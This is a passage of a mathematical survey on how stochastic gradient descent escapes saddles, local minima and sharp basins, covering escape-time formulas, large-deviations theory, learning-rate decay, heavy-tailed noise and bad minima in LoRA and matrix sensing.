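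The risk of losing needed directions is greatest early in training, when the weights are small and the network is near a saddle. Ziyin and colleagues suggest this is why transformers need a warm-up period, in which the learning rate starts low and rises gradually. A low rate lets the signal outweigh the noise until the network has left the saddle.

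## Local minima behind a barrier

The *basin of attraction* of a local minimum is the set of points from which descent along the exact gradient leads to that minimum. To leave the basin, SGD must climb to its edge against the gradient, whereas it leaves a saddle by moving downhill.

With well-behaved noise, the time this takes grows exponentially with the barrier height divided by the step size. To see why, take one dimension and Gaussian noise of variance σ², and measure time in units of 1/η steps. In one unit, the exact gradient moves the iterate by about −L′(x), and the noise moves it by the average of 1/η draws, which has variance ησ². To climb at speed L′(x), this average must be 2L′(x), half to cancel the gradient and half to move uphill. The probability of that is about

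exp(−2L′(x)²/(ησ²)).

Climbing a small distance dx takes dx/L′(x) units of time. Adding up the exponents on the way to a barrier of height Δ gives a probability of about

exp(−2Δ/(ησ²)).

A faster climb needs more noise and a slower one needs it for longer, so both are less likely.

### A double well at several step sizes

The loss L(x) = x⁴/4 − x²/2 has minima at −1 and 1 and a barrier of height ¼ between them. A classical formula due to Kramers puts the expected number of steps to cross from one well to the other at about

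(2π/(η√(2 · 1))) · exp(2Δ/(ησ²)),

where 2 and 1 are the sizes of the curvatures at the minimum and at the top. The table compares this with the typical time to leave a saddle with curvature −1, again with σ = 1.

| Step size | Leaving the saddle | Crossing the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15 | 6,600 |
| 0.05 | 37 | 2.0 million |
| 0.01 | 265 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |

Halving the step size η from 0.1 to 0.05 multiplies the time to escape the saddle by 2.5 and the time to cross the barrier by 300. On the steepest part of the climb, the noise must average 0.77 per step. At η = 0.1 the average is over ten draws and 0.77 is 2.4 standard deviations, while at η = 0.01 it is over a hundred draws and 0.77 is 7.7 standard deviations.

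The high-probability bound on the escape time is only a few times the mean. After a failed attempt to cross the barrier, a run soon falls back to the bottom of the well and starts again, so the escape time is close to exponentially distributed. About 99% of runs cross within 4.6 times the mean, or 30,000 steps at η = 0.1.

### The time to reach a global minimum

*The Global Convergence Time of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Landscapes* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2025) extends this estimate to many dimensions, many minima and other noise distributions. The theorem assumes that the loss has a Lipschitz gradient and finitely many connected sets of critical points. The noise must have some variance in every direction, and its tails must be no heavier than a Gaussian's. The theorem does not cover factorised losses because their gradients are not Lipschitz.

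The definition of the barrier starts from the stochastic gradient g at a point x. Let

H(x, p) = log E[exp(−p · g)],

and let ℓ(x, v) be the maximum over p of v · p − H(x, p). The probability that n steps near x move the iterate with average velocity v, per unit of step size, is then about exp(−nℓ(x, v)). For Gaussian noise,

ℓ(x, v) = ‖v + ∇L(x)‖²/(2σ²),

which is zero only when the iterate follows the exact gradient. The *action* of a path is the integral of ℓ along it, and the cost of moving between two critical points is the smallest action of any path from one to the other. With Gaussian noise, moving downhill along the gradient costs nothing, and climbing directly to a neighbouring pass costs 2/σ² times the height gained. If the noise is bounded and the slope is steeper than the largest draw, the cost can be infinite, as in the earlier example of two regions that SGD never leaves. Azizian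 and colleagues assume that all the costs are finite.

Let τ be the first step at which SGD comes within a given small distance of a global minimum. For any tolerance ε > 0 and small enough η, they prove that

exp((E − ε)/η) ≤ E[τ] ≤ exp((E + ε)/η),

where the energy E depends on the starting point and on all the costs. (The lower bound also requires the global minimum to attract nearby points strongly enough.) The two bounds have the same exponent in the limit but can be far apart in practice. At η = 0.01, a tolerance of 0.05 allows an error by a factor of about 150 in either direction.

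The energy can depend on minima that are not on the way to the solution. In one two-dimensional test function, the critical points form a chain from the global minimum through a pass, the starting minimum and a second pass to a deeper trap. The exponent in the mean time to reach the global minimum is 2/(ησ²) times the height of the first pass above the trap, because some runs fall into the trap and take so long to return that they dominate the mean.

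This mean can be misleading. Suppose the starting minimum has loss 0, the pass towards the solution 1, the other pass 1.2 and the trap −1, with ησ²/2 = 0.1. Ignoring constant factors, about 88% of runs go directly to the solution, in a time of order e¹⁰, or 22,000. The other 12% fall into the trap and take a time of order e²² to get out. The mean is of order e²⁰, about 500 million, so it is a poor guide for someone who can do several independent runs. Azizian and colleagues simulated 500 runs for each step size and also saw two groups of times, roughly matching direct and indirect routes. The mean grew exponentially with 1/η at close to the predicted rate.

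### The large-deviations proof

The proof adapts Freidlin and Wentzell's theory, which estimates the probabilities of very unlikely paths. It samples the SGD iterates once every 1/η steps. Over a fixed number of these intervals, SGD stays close to a given path with probability about exp(−action/η). The probability that SGD strays from every path with action at most s is at most about exp(−s/η).

A separate lemma shows that, from anywhere in a bounded region, SGD returns near some critical point within order 1/η steps, and that much longer delays are exponentially unlikely. This return time is short compared with the waiting times at the minima, so the proof can treat the run as a Markov chain that moves between critical points with probabilities of about exp(−cost/η).

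For such a chain, the expected time to reach a target is a ratio of two sums over graphs. In one sum, every critical point has a route to the target in each graph, and in the other, the starting point has none. As η shrinks, the graph with the lowest total cost dominates each sum, so E is the difference between these two costs. This calculation accounts for every detour without listing the possible routes.

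### Learning-rate decay

The exponential time is a result about a fixed step size. In *Learning Rate Decay Can Exponentially Accelerate SGD for Global Optimization*, Ozgul, Herman and colleagues (2026) compare fixed and shrinking steps on losses such as

f(x) = φ(x₁) + … + φ(x_d),

where φ has one global minimum, one higher local minimum a, and a barrier of height Δ above a. Gaussian noise with variance 1 acts on each coordinate. Near the global minimum, noise keeps the loss about dη/4 above its lowest value, so an average excess of ε requires a step size of about 4ε/d. The authors therefore consider fixed step sizes of at most Cε/d for some constant C. If every coordinate starts at a, they prove that

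E[τ] ≥ exp(Δd/(2Cε))

for large enough d, where τ is the first step at which the excess loss is below ε. In their experiments φ(x) = (x² − 1)² + 0.3x, for which Δ is 0.72. With ε = 0.1 and C = 4, the formula gives 7,800 steps for d = 10 and 61 million for d = 20.

The proof needs to follow only one coordinate, since the loss stays too high until that coordinate leaves its well. The progress quantity is

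W(x) = exp((φ(x) − φ(a))/η),

which equals 1 at the start and exp(h/η) at height h. At a point with slope g, one step changes log W by about −g² + gξ, where ξ is a standard Gaussian. This multiplies the expected value of W by about exp(−g²/2), apart from a factor close to 1 that comes from the curvature. W therefore tends to fall wherever the slope is large compared with √η. Closer to a it may rise, but W is at most a constant there, so its expected increase per step is at most C₁η for some constant C₁.

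Let τ_h be the exit time from the part of the well below height h. Subtracting C₁η per step from W and freezing the process at τ_h gives a supermartingale. Since W is normally at least exp(h/η) at the exit, Markov's inequality gives

P(τ_h ≤ n) ≤ (1 + C₁ηn)·exp(−h/η) + 2n·exp(−r²/(8η²)).

The last term covers draws large enough to jump a fixed distance r past the edge. At n = 2·exp(h/η), the right-hand side tends to zero as η does, so for small η most runs are still inside and the mean exit time is at least exp(h/η).

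The theorem sets h = Δ/2, which gives the exponent Δ/(2η), a quarter of the true 2Δ/η. The result should be much closer to the true exponent if h is close to Δ and the exponent of W is multiplied by a factor just below 2. At exactly 2, the expected effects of slope and noise cancel, so nothing is left to offset the curvature term.

A rough calculation shows that decaying the step size lets SGD reach the right wells with large steps and then settle in them with small ones. At a fixed step size η, SGD spends time at each point roughly in proportion to exp(−2f/η). The good well of φ is 0.6 deeper than the bad one, so each coordinate is in the wrong well with probability about exp(−1.2/η). For all d coordinates to be in the right well with probability 1 − δ, a step size of about 1.2/log(d/δ) is small enough. At that step size, crossing the barrier takes time proportional to exp(1.43/η), or (d/δ)^1.2,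 which is polynomial in d. For d = 100 and δ = 0.01, the step size is 0.13 and a typical crossing takes roughly half a million steps. At the step size of 0.004 needed for the final accuracy, a crossing would take over 10¹⁵⁵ steps.

Ozgul and colleagues consider losses that are, possibly after a rotation, a sum of functions that each depend on a bounded number of coordinates and have a unique minimum. They assume that SGD approaches its long-run distribution about as fast as the corresponding continuous process. Under these conditions, they prove that a schedule falling in equal decrements from a constant to order ε²/d reaches an excess loss below ε with probability at least ⅔, in a number of steps polynomial in d and 1/ε. The schedule doesn't depend on how the coordinates are grouped. No schedule can work for every loss, because global optimisation is NP-hard in general.

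In the experiments, decaying schedules solved the double-well problem in 400 dimensions in a median of 8 million steps. They also solved a version with coupled coordinates, which the theorem doesn't cover. The comparison put fixed step sizes at a disadvantage, because those runs used the smallest rate in the decaying schedule. A run counted as finished once every coordinate was within 0.5 of the minimum, which doesn't require such small steps. For d = 35, the schedule began at 0.14, and by the rough calculation, a fixed rate of 0.14 would have kept all coordinates in the right well about 99% of the time.

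### Escape in a single jump

The exponential law assumes that a single noise draw is very unlikely to carry the iterate over the rim. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Wang, Oh and Rhee, 2021) studies heavy-tailed noise, where the probability of a draw larger than x falls roughly like x^(−α), with α > 1. To cross a distance r in one step, SGD needs a draw of about r/η, so the escape time is of order η^(−α). If the probability is exactly x^(−1.5) and r = 1, a large enough draw arrives on average every 1,000 steps at η = 0.01 and every 32,000 steps at η = 0.001. The only feature of the basin's shape that matters is its width, because the iterate jumps over the barrier instead of climbing it.

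In one dimension, the suitably scaled exit time provably converges to an exponential distribution as η shrinks. The number of steps needed to escape with probability 1 − δ therefore grows like log(1/δ) in this limit.

Gradient clipping, which caps the length of each step at some b, prevents one large jump from crossing a wide basin. SGD then needs k = r/b jumps, rounded up, before the gradient pulls it back. The escape time becomes

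η^(−(k(α−1)+1)),

up to factors that vary slowly. With α = 1.5 and η = 0.001, two jumps take on the order of a million steps and three take about 30 million. Clipped SGD thus leaves narrow basins much sooner than wide ones, and as η shrinks it spends nearly all its time in the widest, provided that typical jumps connect all the basins. In Wang and Rhee (2025), *Global Dynamics of Heavy-Tailed SGDs in Nonconvex Loss Landscape*, the result covers many dimensions and whole trajectories.

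In the 2021 simulations with η = 0.001, SGD with light-tailed noise never left its first minimum, while SGD with heavy-tailed noise moved among all four minima. It is less clear whether ordinary training has heavy-tailed noise. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that many networks have light-tailed gradient noise and propose adding heavy tails artificially. The asymptotics are also limited because noise from sampling a finite dataset is bounded at any given weights, so for small enough η no draw is as large as r/η.

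### Noise that grows with the loss

For squared loss, an example with a larger error produces a larger gradient, so sampling noise grows as the iterate climbs. In *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021) approximate the noise variance along the escape path by 2L(x)h/B, where h is the curvature at the minimum and B the batch size. Substituting this for σ² in the climbing calculation changes the exponent to

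(B/(ηh))·log(L_s/L_m),

where L_m is the loss at the minimum and L_s the loss at the pass. The escape time grows like a power of the ratio L_s/L_m instead of exponentially in the difference. Suppose B/(ηh) = 10. A minimum with loss 1 below a pass at 2 has a factor of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. A minimum with loss 0.1 below a pass at 1.1 has the same barrier height but a factor of 11¹⁰, or 26 billion.

The escape time follows a power law in the loss ratio, but it is still exponential in B/η, so halving η squares the factor in each example. Mori and colleagues' full formula adds 1 − n/2 to the power, where n is the number of sharply curved directions, so minima with many such directions are easier to leave. They derive it for a continuous-time approximation, assuming that the sharp directions stay fixed throughout the basin and that the size of a training example's error is unrelated to its gradient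 direction. The formula is therefore a physical estimate and not a bound for SGD itself, though experiments on linear regression and a neural network support it.

### Minima too sharp for SGD

Some minima need no climb against the average motion, because the step size makes them unstable. Wu, Wang and Su (2022), in *The alignment property of SGD noise*, study minima with zero squared loss. The noise there is zero, but just outside the minimum it is proportional to the loss and concentrated in the sharp directions. For SGD on the linearised model, they show that

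E[L(t+1)] ≥ (μη²‖H‖²/B)·E[L(t)],

where ‖H‖² is the sum of the squared curvatures and μ measures how well the noise aligns with the sharp directions. If the factor exceeds 1, the expected loss grows exponentially. Moving from loss ε to a loss of order 1 then takes about log(1/ε) steps, divided by the logarithm of the factor.

Suppose a minimum has nine directions of curvature 5, with η = 0.1 and μ = B = 1. GD is stable there because each curvature is below the limit of 2/η = 20. But ‖H‖² is 225, so the expected SGD loss grows at least 2.25-fold per step and rises from 10⁻⁶ to 1 in at most 18 steps.

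As with the saddle that attracts SGD, growth of the mean doesn't prove that a typical run escapes. The theorem also describes only the linearised model, so it doesn't establish whether a run ends up in another basin. Wu and colleagues partly addressed these gaps with experiments. They found sharp minima with GD and then switched to SGD at the same learning rate, so that only noise could cause the escape. In small networks, SGD reached a high loss within about ten steps. They also show that the growth of the noise matters, because if its variance stays bounded and GD is stable, the expected loss in the linearised model rises at most linearly with time.

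### Sticking near the top

A run that climbs to the top of the barrier may stay there for a while. In *Convergence, Sticking and Escape*, Dudukalov, Logachov and colleagues (2025) study how long SGD remains near a maximum in one dimension. For the loss −x²/2, with a start within distance η of the maximum and noise of finite variance, the threshold number of steps is (1/(2η))·log(1/η), the leading term of the typical saddle time. As η shrinks, SGD converges in probability to the maximum if the number of steps is a fixed fraction of this threshold, and escapes if it is a fixed multiple greater than 1.

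Flatter tops hold SGD longer. If the first K derivatives vanish and the next does not, the gradient at distance r is of order rᴷ. Over n steps the noise moves the iterate by about η√n and the gradient by about ηnrᴷ. Setting both equal to r gives

r = η^(1/(K+1)) and n = η^(−2K/(K+1)).

Dudukalov and colleagues prove that SGD stays within about this distance for about n steps, up to slowly varying factors. For a top shaped like −x⁴, K is 3 and n is 1,000 at η = 0.01, compared with 100 for a quadratic top. As K grows, n approaches 1/η², the time a random walk takes to cross a flat region.

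A V-shaped top doesn't hold SGD in this way, because the slope is constant on each side. SGD may cross the top a few times but then moves steadily down one side. In one example with slopes of 5 on the left and 1 on the right, SGD went down the right side in 72% of simulated runs, which matches the exact limit to the nearest percent. So even a run that reaches the top has a substantial chance of falling back into the basin it came from.

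### Bad minima in low-rank adaptation

Most of the factorised models with escape guarantees in earlier sections had no bad local minima. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune large pretrained networks, may have them. It freezes a weight matrix W₀ and trains a correction ABᵀ of rank at most r. Training starts with a random A and B = 0, so the correction is initially zero.

Kim, Kim and Ryu (2025), in *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum*, assume that full fine-tuning has a global minimum X* of rank r* ≤ r. Let α be a lower bound on the curvature of the loss between X* and nearby low-rank matrices, and β an upper bound on its curvature along certain directions. They consider second-order stationary points, where the gradient is zero and no direction curves downwards. If β < 2α, every such point near enough to X* is a global minimum. Otherwise there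 may be others, but each has full rank r, and its smallest singular value is at least 2α/β times its r*-th largest. Its squared distance from X* is at least

(σ²_{r*+1} + … + σ²_r) / (1 − 2ασ_{r*}/(βσ_r)),

where σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the singular values of the bad solution.

Kim and colleagues estimated β/α at about 8 for a language model at r = 8. If r* = 3 and all eight singular values of a bad solution equal 1, the bound implies that it is at least 2.6 from X*. Fine-tuning corrections are usually small, so X* should be close to the starting point and such a solution far from it. Weight decay also favours small, low-rank corrections, as the rank-lowering jumps in deep linear networks suggest. Kim and colleagues argue from this that training avoids the bad minima, but they do not prove it.

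Their experiment on sentiment classification supports it. The standard start led to a low-rank solution, whereas a large random start led to a high-rank solution with a large norm and poor test accuracy. Smaller random starts did not lead to the bad solution. The curvature estimates came from 1,000 random samples, which could miss the worst directions. At r = 64 the estimate of α was negative, so the theorem didn't apply. In this explanation, training avoids the bad minima because of where it starts, and noise plays almost no part, though it may help training avoid saddles.

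### Removing a barrier in matrix sensing

Matrix sensing can also have bad minima when there are few measurements or when some directions count much more than others. A small example has a target matrix M with a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. The three measurements are M₁₁ + ½M₂₂, (√3/2)M₂₂ and 2M₁₂. Fitting M by xxᵀ with x = (a, b) gives the loss

(a² + b²/2 − 1)² + ¾b⁴ + 4a²b².

The solutions are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), but (0, 1/√2) is a local minimum with loss 0.75. The lowest pass out of it has loss 0.762, so the barrier is 0.012 high. With Gaussian noise of variance 1, the exponential factor in the escape time is 11 at η = 0.01 but 22 billion at η = 0.001.

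A deterministic method can escape the bad minimum without increasing the loss if the model is given a second column. With one column, increasing a improves the fit to the first measurement but also creates an off-diagonal entry, which raises the loss by more than the better fit lowers it. A second column (c, 0) adds c² to the top left entry of the fitted matrix and changes nothing else. For small c this lowers the loss by 1.5c², so the bad minimum becomes a strict saddle. This direction can be found from the gradient with respect to the fitted matrix, without a random search. At η = 0.001, GD initially multiplies c by about 1.003 per step, and at that rate c would grow from 0.001 to 1 in about 2,300 steps. With two columns, the model can represent every positive semidefinite 2 × 2 matrix, and every remaining second-order stationary point is a solution.

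### Landscape or noise

These cases support the view that a benign landscape matters more than noise. In the theory of Azizian and colleagues, the energy is zero from every starting point exactly when there are no bad local minima. They cite results that, under some conditions, networks have no bad minima if a hidden layer is at least as wide as the number of training examples, and that with much narrower layers, the bad minima that remain can be made very shallow. With Gaussian noise, halving the barrier has the same effect on the exponent as doubling the step size η. When η is small, a barrier that doesn't shrink with it is practically impassable, so successful training needs a good starting point or a different parametrisation.

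The absence of bad minima guarantees only that the time to reach a global minimum is less than exponential in 1/η. It doesn't rule out a plateau that takes d^(k−1) samples to cross, and GD can stay at a saddle that noise would help it leave. The landscape alone also can't explain the effect of step-size decay, since large early steps let SGD cross the same barriers. For fixed small steps and light-tailed noise, the landscape largely determines whether SGD reaches a global minimum in a feasible time. At larger steps, the result also depends on the noise, through the ratio of barrier height to ησ² and the stability of each minimum.
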